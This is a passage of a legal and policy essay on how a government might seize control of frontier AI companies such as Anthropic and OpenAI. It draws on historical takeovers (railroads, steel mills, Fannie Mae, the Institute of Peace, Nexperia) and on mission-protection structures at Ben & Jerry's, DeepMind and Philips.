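| All the stock | $200 million | $1.4 trillion |
| 51%, if there were only one class | $102 million | $714 billion |
| Control shares only, valued at 10% | $20 million | $140 billion |
| Control shares only, valued at 1% | $2 million | $14 billion |

Porcaro expects the price to be well below $1.4 trillion but above zero, since control of Anthropic is clearly worth something. He calls the approach novel enough that a court might be skeptical. He notes that other companies that concentrate control in a few hands have the same weakness.

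To be safe, a government would want both classes of shares, because the limits on the trust's power would make Class T alone unreliable.

### What a court would make the government pay

American courts usually set just compensation at fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. This favors Porcaro's conclusion, because the government would not have to pay for the military value of controlling a frontier AI company, which it might put at hundreds of billions of dollars.

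The Class T share has no market, so government lawyers could argue that its owner has lost almost nothing of monetary value. Courts can depart from market value when it is too hard to determine or when using it would be plainly unjust, and the trust would argue that both conditions apply.

Prices of other companies' shares are only a weak guide to the value of control. Porcaro mentions that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at a slight discount to its voting shares. But Alphabet's founders control the company, so the discount reflects the value of votes that cannot change the outcome. A buyer who could gain control would presumably pay much more for voting shares.

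The founders have a better claim to a large sum than the trust does. They could show that bidders regularly pay a premium for control, and that their Class A stock would fall in value once they lost it. An owner who loses part of a property can often claim compensation for damage to the rest. However, the founders' company owns the Class F share, while the founders and others own the Class A stock, so the government would argue that these are separate properties with different owners.

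The price is therefore very uncertain, but even at 10% it would be about a fifth of what a 51% stake would cost if Anthropic had a single class of stock. No amount of money paid to the trust would let its trustees choose directors.

### Whether the president could do it alone

No current statute plainly lets the president take the stock of an American company, and courts may block a president who acts without one, as the Supreme Court did in the steel seizure case. Porcaro acknowledges that shareholders would raise this objection. It is probably Anthropic's best defense, because a court could stop the seizure instead of only deciding how much the government must pay.

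If Congress authorized a seizure, the low price would matter less than it seems, because Congress could also regulate the company directly or pass a bill like Sanders's, which provides no compensation. The low price is most useful to a president acting in an emergency, who needs a plausible legal basis and a sum he can find without asking Congress. Even then, courts might be slow to intervene if the emergency looked real.

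### Claims by the other stockholders

Anthropic's other stockholders would keep their shares, but the shares might be worth much less. If the price fell by 20%, these stockholders would lose about $280 billion, twice the cost of the control shares at 10%. The seizure might not be cheap if the government had to compensate them for any of that loss.

Porcaro thinks the investors' claim is surprisingly weak, because they never controlled the company and the prospectus warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. He thinks they would have a better claim if the government shut Anthropic down than if it ran the business much as before. That seems right, though a government that used most of Anthropic's computing power for military work would fall somewhere between those two cases.

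The rescue of AIG, an insurance company, shows how hard it is for shareholders to win compensation after a government takes control of their company. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion and demanded a 79.9% interest in return. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued for at least $25 billion, arguing that the government had taken control without just compensation.

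In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had no legal power to take a 79.9% stake in AIG. But he awarded nothing because, as Varottil (2015) summarizes it, the shareholders had suffered no loss. Without the government's loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out that ruling, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and that a shareholder could not bring it.

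The reasoning about bankruptcy would not apply to a healthy company like Anthropic, but the appeals court's reasoning could still block a lawsuit by Class A stockholders. If they complain that the government damaged the company, a court may decide that only Anthropic can sue, and the government would control Anthropic. AIG's board had refused to join Starr's lawsuit. The trust and the founders' company would not have this problem, because the government would have taken property that belonged to them.

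### Whether the shares would keep their power

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote and expires once too few founders work at Anthropic. If a government seized the share and five of the seven founders resigned, the government would lose those votes about three months later, and the Class A stockholders would hold all the general votes. The founders could therefore undo part of the seizure by resigning, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

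The government would keep the Class T share and its four board seats, but many of the company's researchers might leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Their departure would hurt the government more than an ordinary investor, because the government would want the company for its ability to build new models. It would still have the existing weights, which might be enough if it wanted only one particular model.

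A forced transfer might also end a share's special rights. Founders' shares at many technology companies turn into ordinary shares when their owner sells them. If a similar rule in a company's certificate were read to cover government seizures, a government that took a control share might get only one ordinary vote. The government's lawyers would argue that the rule covers only voluntary sales, or that the government had taken the voting rights as well as the share. The government could also take the founders' company instead of the share, so that the share never changed hands. A statute could override the rule, as Sanders's bill does with limits on issuing stock.

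### A controlling shareholder that is hard to sue

Suppose the seizure succeeds and the new directors agree to supply the government with $5 billion of AI services for $1 billion. If a private controlling shareholder got such a deal, the other shareholders could sue in Delaware, and the controlling shareholder might have to prove that the deal was fair. Days after the AIG rescue, Haas (2008) asked in *Will Uncle Sam be a Controlling Stockholder with Fiduciary Duties at AIG?* whether the same rule would apply to the government. He thought it seemed to, because AIG was a Delaware company, but he left the question of sovereign immunity to others.

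Shareholders seem to have less legal protection when the US government controls their company. *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (Kahan and Rock, 2011) examines what happens to those protections after bailouts like AIG's. In a related article on Delaware, Kahan and Rock explain that people can sue the government and its agents only in federal court, and only under laws in which the government has agreed to be sued. A claim under Delaware law that the government treated other shareholders unfairly usually does not qualify. Morris (2014), in *When a Bailout Is a Taking*, likewise finds that the usual duties of care and loyalty seem not to apply when the United States takes a controlling position.

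Porcaro's kind of seizure would make this problem worse. In the example, the underpriced contract costs Anthropic $4 billion. If the government owned 79.9% of the company, as it did with AIG, it would bear about $3.2 billion of that loss as a shareholder, which would give it some reason to pay a fair price. If it held only the two control shares, it would bear none of the loss.

The directors would still owe duties under Delaware law. A Class A stockholder with $2 million of stock could sue them over the balancing duty, but could not easily sue the officials who had chosen the directors and told them what to do.

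The government tried to keep its distance from AIG by putting the stock in a trust, where three private trustees voted it on the Treasury's behalf. Kahan and Rock considered such trusts, separate management companies and later review by courts, and concluded that none held much promise for preventing political interference. They thought the realistic choices were to invent better structures or to end government control quickly.

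AIG's history supports their pessimism. Officials were able to replace its chief executive in September 2008, months before the trust existed, because the company needed their loan. A future Congress might put Anthropic's control shares in a similar trust to reassure customers and staff. But Anthropic would still need government contracts and permission to export its models, so officials could pressure its managers without a vote by the trustees.

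## Past seizures of management and what became of the boards

A government can run a company without taking its shares by giving orders to its existing managers. American presidents did this to railroads, coal mines, steel mills and a department-store chain between 1917 and 1952. No government has yet done this to a frontier AI company, so these cases and a few recent ones are the best evidence of what would happen to such a company's board.

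### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

In August 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed an army funding act with a clause that let the president take control of transportation systems in wartime. President Wilson used this power to take over the railroads on December 28, 1917, after war traffic had jammed them, and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge.

In his proclamation, Wilson told boards and officers to keep running their lines as usual until McAdoo ordered otherwise. In May 1918 McAdoo replaced the railroad presidents with federal managers who answered only to his administration and not to the boards. Many of these managers had been executives of the same railroads.

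The boards continued to exist. They collected the rent the government paid, managed the companies' debts and declared dividends, although a 1918 statute stopped them from paying more than their usual rate without the president's approval. They had no say over trains, wages or fares.

In Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Ault (1921), the Supreme Court held that a railroad company was not liable for events during federal control, because the government had been running the railroad. A 1918 statute allowed people with claims to sue the government instead. If a law putting an AI company under government management lacked such a clause, people harmed by the company's models might be unable to sue either the company or the government.

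The 1918 statute set the rent the government paid for each railroad at the railroad's average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917. That formula was reasonable for a mature industry but would badly underpay a fast-growing one. An AI company that had earned $1 billion, $4 billion and $16 billion in the previous three years would get $7 billion a year, less than half of its latest annual profit.

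The government returned the railroads on March 1, 1920, after 26 months, and the boards resumed control.

### A coal mine whose managers became federal agents

On May 1, 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of coal mines to avert a national strike. One mine belonged to the Pewee Coal Company, whose case reached the Supreme Court as United States v. Pewee Coal (1951). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government required mine officials to agree to act as its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property!"

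The managers kept their jobs but took orders from the Interior Department. The seizure came about eight weeks before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which expressly let the president take over mines and factories threatened by strikes. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Pewee wanted only money and did not ask the Court to decide whether Roosevelt had had the power to act.

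The government held the mine until October 12, 1943, and the mine lost $36,128.96 in that time. A lower court awarded the company $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase that a federal board had recommended. The Supreme Court upheld the award five to four, almost eight years after the seizure.

The five justices in the majority disagreed about who should pay when the government runs a business at a loss. Justice Black, writing for four of them, reasoned that the government had become the proprietor, so it was entitled to the profits and had to bear the losses. Justice Reed, the fifth, would have made the government pay only for losses it caused. Pewee got only 6% of its loss because it had not appealed for the rest.

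The difference could be very large for an AI company that spends more than it earns. Suppose a company would have lost $3 billion over five months on its own, but lost $4 billion under government control because officials moved its computing power from paying customers to military work. Black's rule would make the government bear the whole $4 billion, and Reed's only $1 billion. Reed's rule is probably the safer guide, because Black's had only four votes. Neither rule would give the directors any power over how the government used the computers.

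### Montgomery Ward's refusal to cooperate

Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, would not act as the government's agent. In April 1944 he refused a federal order to extend a union contract, and Roosevelt had the company's Chicago operations seized. Two soldiers carried Avery out of his office in a chair. The government returned the property within two weeks, but the dispute continued, and in late December the Army seized stores and warehouses in seven cities.

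Ward's executives refused to cooperate, so the Army put its own officers in charge. The officers controlled only the seized properties. Avery and his board kept running the rest of the company and fought the seizure in court.

Montgomery Ward's best argument concerned the wording of the War Labor Disputes Act, which covered facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of goods needed for the war. In January 1945, a federal judge in Chicago ruled that the seizure was unlawful because a retailer did not produce anything. The Army kept control of the stores while the government appealed, and in June an appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but never decided it, because the Army returned the stores in October, after the war ended.

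Avery's resistance made the takeover harder and more embarrassing for the government but did not shorten it. The company won its first ruling within about a month but did not get its stores back for another nine months. A government can prolong a seizure by appealing, then avoid a final ruling by returning the property.

### The steel mills

The companies did much better in the steel seizure case, mainly because they challenged the president's power at once. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop production. Sawyer asked the company presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States, and they ran the mills under protest.

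Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order the steelworkers back to work for 80 days. Congress had passed that act over his veto and unions hated it, so his lawyers claimed no statutory authority. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Justice Department's Holmes Baldridge told the trial judge that courts were powerless to control the president's emergency powers.

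The judge ruled against the government at the end of April, but an appeals court let it keep the mills while the case continued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the companies. Black (1952) held in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. The companies got their mills back, and the workers went on strike.

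The government had also argued that the companies should wait and sue for compensation, which would have left them in Pewee's position. Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation when officials took property unlawfully. An owner who thinks a seizure is unauthorized has a strong reason to ask for the property back immediately, because compensation may not be available later.

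### Justice Jackson's three categories

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. The table applies his three categories of presidential power to an AI company.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | AI example |
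|---|---|---|
| Expressly or implicitly authorized the action | Strongest | A statute lets the president run AI companies in an emergency |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | No statute deals with taking over AI companies |
| Expressly or implicitly opposed the action | Weakest | Congress has rejected a seizure power, and the president acts anyway |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category. Congress had passed several laws on when the government could take over industrial property, and Truman had followed none of them. Congress had also considered adding a seizure power to the Taft–Hartley Act and decided not to.

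If Congress authorized the seizure of an AI company's management, the directors would be very unlikely to stop it. They could still argue that the government had violated a constitutional right or failed to follow the statute, and the company could claim compensation. But the company's mission would not limit the president's power, which would include everything Congress could give him.

Without a new statute, government lawyers would look for authority in old ones. The most promising may be a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that is still in force. It lets the president place mandatory orders for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. If a company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant and operate it, but must pay fair compensation.

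This law would fit an AI company badly. It covers articles and materials that a plant produces, and it is unclear whether access to a model counts as either, much as it was unclear whether a department store engaged in production. An AI company may also have no plant worth seizing. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so soldiers who occupied its offices would not control the servers. The government would need the cloud companies' cooperation or separate legal authority to take over their data centers.

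If the old statutes did not apply, the two sides would disagree about what Congress's silence meant. Anthropic could argue that Congress seems to oppose seizures outside the rules it set, since it put conditions on seizing plants and let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) expire in 1953. The government would reply that those laws concerned factories and that Congress has never decided whether an AI company may be seized. If the government were right, the case would fall in the middle category, where Jackson thought the outcome would depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on theory.

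Courts have sometimes sided with presidents who acted without clear authority from Congress. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran to carry out a hostage deal. No statute plainly allowed this, but Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Congress has no comparable record of accepting seizures of software companies.

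An AI company's military contracts could also weaken its case. In 1941, as attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of a strike-bound aircraft plant owned by North American Aviation. He later distinguished that seizure from the seizure of the steel mills, partly because the aircraft company had binding contracts to supply the government with defense items. OpenAI's Pentagon contract might let government lawyers argue that OpenAI resembles the aircraft company. The comparison is imperfect, because Jackson also pointed to a wartime statute on plants that refused government orders, but a company should expect the government to make it.

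If a president seized an AI company in ordinary conditions without a statute authorizing it, the directors would probably win in court. Their chances would be much worse after an AI system had caused a disaster, because judges might hesitate to return control to the people who built the system.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress can avoid most of these arguments by writing a law specifically to displace a company's governance. The clearest example is the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which Congress passed in July 2008 as mortgage losses threatened Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both had shareholders and boards but existed under federal charters to support the mortgage market.

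The act let a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put either company into conservatorship. The conservator immediately takes over "all rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of the company "and of any stockholder, officer, or director". It can run the business, transfer assets and cancel contracts it considers burdensome. No court may "restrain or affect" its exercise of those powers, except in the few ways the act allows.

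The act also made it easy for directors to consent. A board's consent is one of the grounds for appointing a conservator, and directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders for doing so. In early September 2008, officials told the two boards that the government would act with or without their agreement, and both boards consented. Each company had 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator. Neither did, and by then the conservator had the power to decide whether the company would go to court.

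FHFA replaced both chief executives. That November it set up new boards and returned much of the everyday supervision to them, so the companies look fairly normal from outside. But Fannie Mae has told investors in its annual reports that its directors owe fiduciary duties only to the conservator. They do not have to consider the interests of the company or its shareholders unless the conservator directs them to.

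A director who now owes duties to someone else can still chair meetings, question executives and approve budgets, so the change is easy to miss. In March 2025, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, removed more than a dozen directors from the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chairman of both. Officials described the conservatorships as temporary in 2008, but both were still in place at the end of 2025.

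### What the shareholders recovered

The shareholders kept their stock, but the Treasury supported the companies in return for new preferred stock and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock. In August 2012, FHFA and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all the companies' profits would go to the Treasury. Shareholders sued, and estimated that the companies had paid at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old terms.

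In Collins v. Yellen (2021), the Supreme Court rejected shareholders' claim that the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) had exceeded its powers as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The justices read the 2008 act that created the agency as allowing it to serve its own interests and, through them, the public's, even when another choice would be better for the company. Because the agency had acted within its powers, the act barred courts from undoing what it did.

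The Court did agree with the shareholders that the act violated the Constitution by letting the president dismiss FHFA's director only for cause. But it refused to cancel the 2012 change on that ground, and the shareholders failed to show in later proceedings that the limit had harmed them. President Biden dismissed the director on the day of the ruling. An AI conservator that Congress meant to be independent could therefore end up answering directly to the president.

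A separate group of shareholders sued for breach of contract, arguing that the 2012 change violated the duty of good faith implied in the terms of their shares. The first jury could not agree. In August 2023, almost 15 years after the takeover and 11 years after the change, a second jury awarded them $612.4 million. The award is about half of one percent of the $124 billion, although the jury was measuring the fall in the share price, not the money that went to the Treasury.

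The verdict shows that a private contract can keep some value during a conservatorship. The shares' terms entitled shareholders to fair treatment, and the jury awarded them damages for the breach. They gained no votes, and the conservator remained in control.

If Congress applied the same wording to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would still own its Class T share, but the conservator would exercise the share's right to elect directors. The trustees could keep meeting and appointing their successors, but they would have no power over the company. At OpenAI, the conservator would take over the Foundation's Class N votes and might cancel the contract that lets the safety committee approve the company's decisions. The Foundation would keep its other assets and could claim limited damages if the contract were cancelled. Neither company could prevent this by changing its certificate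 of incorporation, because the conservator would also hold the powers the certificate grants.

Temporary control can also leave the public with fewer rights. In Herron v. Fannie Mae (2017), a whistleblower claimed that the company had violated her constitutional right to free speech, which binds only government bodies. The D.C. Circuit held that Fannie Mae was still private for constitutional purposes because the government's control was not permanent. An AI company in conservatorship might likewise follow the government's instructions without being bound by the constitutional limits that apply to an agency.

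### The US Institute of Peace

In the 2025 takeover of the US Institute of Peace, the president removed the board first and the courts considered the law afterwards. Congress founded the Institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation that works to resolve conflicts abroad. Three of its fifteen directors, including the secretaries of state and defense, hold their seats because of their government jobs. The president appoints the other twelve with the Senate's approval, but the statute limits the president's power to dismiss them.

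On March 14, 2025, President Trump dismissed the appointed directors of the United States Institute of Peace without using any of the grounds for removal in the statute. The three remaining directors replaced the Institute's president and transferred its headquarters to the government's property agency. On March 17, government staff entered the building and expelled the Institute's leaders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. Officers from three law enforcement agencies took part in the confrontation.

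The Institute and five of the dismissed directors sued the next day and asked for an emergency order. Judge Beryl Howell refused on March 19, although she called the officials' conduct "deeply troubling". She reasoned that the directors' lawyers could speak for the Institute only if the dismissals were unlawful, so they could not rely on harm to the Institute until they showed they were likely to win on that question. Anthropic's trustees could have the same problem if a government claimed to have replaced them, because a court might have to decide who the trustees were before hearing their arguments about the company.

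Howell ruled for the directors on May 19 and ordered their reinstatement. She called the takeover a "gross usurpation of power" (JURIST, *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority*, 2025). In her view, the Institute was part of the federal government but not of the executive branch, so the president had to respect the limits on dismissing directors. She found in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025) that by then the headquarters had four staff left and no programs running.

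The directors' victory lasted 39 days, until three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Howell's order on June 27 while the government appealed (*United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, 2025). The judges thought the government was likely to win because brokering peace abroad is an executive power, which the president must be able to control. They also gave more weight to the harm of limiting the president's powers than to the harm to the dismissed directors.

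The government kept changing the Institute while the case continued. Connecticut Public's *Trump is fighting the Institute of Peace in court* (2025) reports that by December its employees had been fired twice. Workers put Trump's name on the building the same month. Devex's *USIP lawyers warn Trump administration’s 10-year deal breaks court orders* reports that in early 2026 the acting president signed a ten-year agreement that would move hundreds of State Department staff into the headquarters. Even if the old directors win, they may return to an institution with almost no employees and a building occupied by State Department staff.

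Their chances worsened on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reversed a judgment in favor of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had dismissed despite similar statutory protection. The D.C. Circuit had paused the Institute's appeal to wait for that decision.

The latest ruling for the directors is modest. On September 30, two of three appeals judges barred the administration from carving Trump's name into the building's facade until the court decides the appeal, according to Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026). The letters already bolted to the building could stay. The court scheduled argument in the appeal for November, 20 months after the dismissals.

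The legal reasoning would not extend easily to Anthropic or OpenAI. The D.C. Circuit treats a corporation as part of the government when the government creates it by a special law, for governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Neither AI company meets any of these conditions, so a president could not use his power over the executive branch to dismiss their directors. The case is better evidence that whoever holds an institution's offices and payroll can change it faster than a court can decide who should run it.

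### Nexperia

The Dutch government and a Dutch court took control of the chipmaker Nexperia within about a week. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. Dutch officials feared that he was moving Nexperia's technology and production out of Europe.

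On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law for protecting supplies in an emergency. The order left the owners and managers of the chipmaker Nexperia in place, but for up to a year the company could not move assets, intellectual property or operations, or change its leadership, without the minister's approval.

The change in management came through ordinary company law. On October 1, three senior Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to intervene, and the government supported them. The Dutch inquiry procedure lets the court take immediate measures when there are well-founded reasons to doubt how a company is being run. The court suspended Zhang that day. Within a week it had appointed an outside director with a decisive vote and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia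 under an independent manager, who could vote them.

Wingtech remained the economic owner of Nexperia but could no longer choose who ran it, and had no quick way to get its votes back. The minister suspended his order on November 19, after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management.

The takeover succeeded legally but caused serious practical problems. China blocked exports from Nexperia's large factory in Guangdong, and the Chinese subsidiary stopped following instructions from Nijmegen. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. A government that took legal control of an AI company might also lack full practical control if some of the company's servers or essential staff were in a country whose government opposed the takeover.

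Nexperia's board did not unite against the state, because some managers wanted the court to act and knew enough about the business to make a convincing case. This matters for mission structures because an AI company's executives could do the same if they thought the founders or trustees were endangering the company. Delaware's courts have narrower powers than the Dutch court to remove managers and appoint outsiders, so the executives would probably need the government's help in another way, such as a new statute.

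### What determined the outcome

The table compares what the owners or directors obtained in each case and how long it took, measured from the start of government control.

| Case | Basis for the takeover | Who ran the organization | What owners or directors obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Wartime statute | Federal managers, many of them former executives | Rent, and control after 26 months |
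| Pewee Coal | Executive order | Its own managers, as federal agents | Control after 5 months and $2,241.26 after 8 years |
| Montgomery Ward, second seizure | Wartime labor statute | Army officers, in the seized properties | Control after 10 months, with no final ruling |
| Steel mills | Claimed presidential power | Company presidents, for the government | Control after 55 days, by court order |
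| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Statute on conservatorship | The conservator, through new executives and boards | A $612.4 million verdict for shareholders after 15 years |
| Institute of Peace | Claimed presidential power | An acting president | Control for 39 days in 2025, then a suspended judgment |
| Nexperia | Emergency order and Dutch company law | Remaining executives and a court-appointed director | Suspension of the minister's order after 7 weeks, but not control |

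In the American cases, a company's own certificate of incorporation never decided who would run it. The courts looked at what Congress had authorized and whether the Constitution allowed it. The terms of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shares mattered to the jury in 2023, but they affected only how much money the shareholders received.

The steel companies are the only owners in the table who recovered lasting control through a court order, which they won by showing that the president had no authority for the seizure. Arguments about compensation took much longer and assumed that the government would keep what it had already used. An AI company's directors should therefore spend the first hours of a seizure challenging the government's legal authority, and ask a court to preserve the existing arrangement while it decides. They would have less time than the steel companies did, because a government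 could return an AI company after 55 days and keep a copy of its model.

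## Structures built to outlast an acquisition or a seizure

Directors who wait for a takeover before defending their company's mission depend on a fast ruling about the government's authority. A company could instead set up protections in advance that take effect when control changes hands. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has tested such protections longer than almost anyone, though against a corporate owner rather than a state.

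### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share authority with an eleven-seat board on which it filled two seats. The other nine directors were independent, chose their own successors, and decided among themselves whether to remove a colleague (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026).

The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand, and it controlled charitable giving. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept all other powers, including the power to appoint the chief executive, through whom it controlled the staff, the money and the website.

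For about twenty years the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his license. The chief executive, against the board's wishes, added a line to the public announcement saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

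At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, under laws against boycotts of Israel. In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank permanently, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. The board sued, and the settlement that December left Zinger in business. Unilever, the owner, had bypassed the board under pressure from several governments, none of which had given the board itself an order. Governments could put the same kind of pressure on an AI company's investors or cloud suppliers.

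### How the owner replaced the directors

In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been getting about $5 million a year, after a dispute over an audit. In December it spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum promptly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. That ended the terms of the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors.

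The remaining independent directors left on January 1, 2026, after declining to certify Magnum's new code of conduct, according to CFO Brew (2026). Six of the eight directors had now left. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) describes the two who stayed as linked to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum said it would appoint an independent chair, who would choose the new directors.

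The former directors challenged the changes in a lawsuit they had begun in 2024. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reports that Castel did so mainly because the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still contest the new eligibility rules and some missed payments.

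Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, quotes Judge Castel conceding that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension". Under the agreement, Ben & Jerry's could get an injunction if Unilever broke its promises. But that right belonged to the company, which was owned by Unilever, the party most likely to break them. The founders' lawyers could have avoided this by expressly giving the right to sue to the independent directors or to an outside charity.

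Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and a plan to replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that co-founder Ben Cohen thinks the company added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement called for.

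In July the Ben & Jerry's Foundation warned that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026). By late October Ben & Jerry's founders were trying to separate the brand from Magnum, according to *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026).

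The independent board therefore still exists on paper, but its original directors did not choose its members. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers are asking whether the structure was ever built to last. It lasted 21 years while the owner cooperated. The owner then stopped cooperating and cleared the board over four and a half years, mostly by using bylaws and money.

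### What Fried and Reiter conclude about AI companies

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, call directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians". They know of only three companies that have let such guardians override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with stock all want the company to make money. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, hurting investors and defeating their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in the West Bank, but their actions left Zinger with permanent rights to sell it there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 at least partly over safety, but he soon returned, and some of the company's most safety-minded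 researchers later left. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's stockholder failsafe lowers this risk but also makes the trust less able to protect anyone. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

Three companies are not much evidence, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes. An essay in Fortune (2026) takes the opposite view, that the experiment worked and executives are now dismantling it. It credits Ben & Jerry's with helping to restore voting rights to more than 1.5 million people in Florida and with giving over $70 million to local groups through its foundation. Nobody can say how much the company contributed to the Florida result, but its board did its job for two decades, so it is hard to call the board a plain failure.

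The paper compares the boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors had narrow powers and controlled neither staff nor budget, while OpenAI's had full legal control of the business. Both boards lost when they confronted the people who kept the business running. Giving a trust more votes would therefore probably not be enough to protect it from a government that controlled the company's contracts and computing power.

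Fried and Reiter also warn regulators that guardians at only one or two firms will do society little good, since unguarded rivals will take whatever work the guarded firms turn down. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, which fits that prediction.

### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind, a London AI lab, tried to negotiate much of its independence after selling itself to Google in 2014. Its founders obtained a promise of an ethics board at the time of the sale, but DeepMind later declined to say who sat on it. The founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. Google ended those talks in 2021 and merged the lab with its own AI research group, Google Brain, in 2023.

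In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the last founder running Google DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Several anonymous engineers told Fortune (2026) that they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down, though one called the leadership change only a "small step" in a longer trend. Google disputes that the firewall is breaking down and says the lab keeps its autonomy in research. The lab has no separate owner or independent board that could settle the disagreement.

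The founders of Ben & Jerry's got detailed terms in 2000 because Unilever still needed their agreement. DeepMind's founders had much less to bargain with after 2014, although Google presumably did not want to lose them. Similarly, an AI company that wants protection from a government needs to get it before it comes to depend on the government's business or goodwill.

### Philips and the occupation of the Netherlands

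The Dutch electronics maker Philips prepared for a German invasion before it came in May 1940 by putting its British and American assets into separate trusts, with a Connecticut bank as the American trustee. The Dutch parliament had just allowed companies to move their legal seats to other parts of the kingdom, and Philips moved its seat to Curaçao, a Dutch colony in the Caribbean. Anton Philips, a co-founder, and his son-in-law Frans Otten, who ran the company, escaped and managed the overseas business from the United States.

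Anton's son Frits stayed in Eindhoven, where German administrators supervised the factories and made them produce for Germany. The trusts protected only the business that was already abroad, not those factories or the people in them. They worked there because a German order had no force in Connecticut, and the American government had its own reasons to keep the business out of German control. It froze Dutch assets on the day of the invasion, so the occupiers could not simply make someone in Eindhoven sign them away.

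For this to work, Philips needed assets worth running outside the Netherlands, managers there with legal authority over them, and a foreign government willing to recognize that authority. A trust deed kept abroad would have achieved very little by itself.

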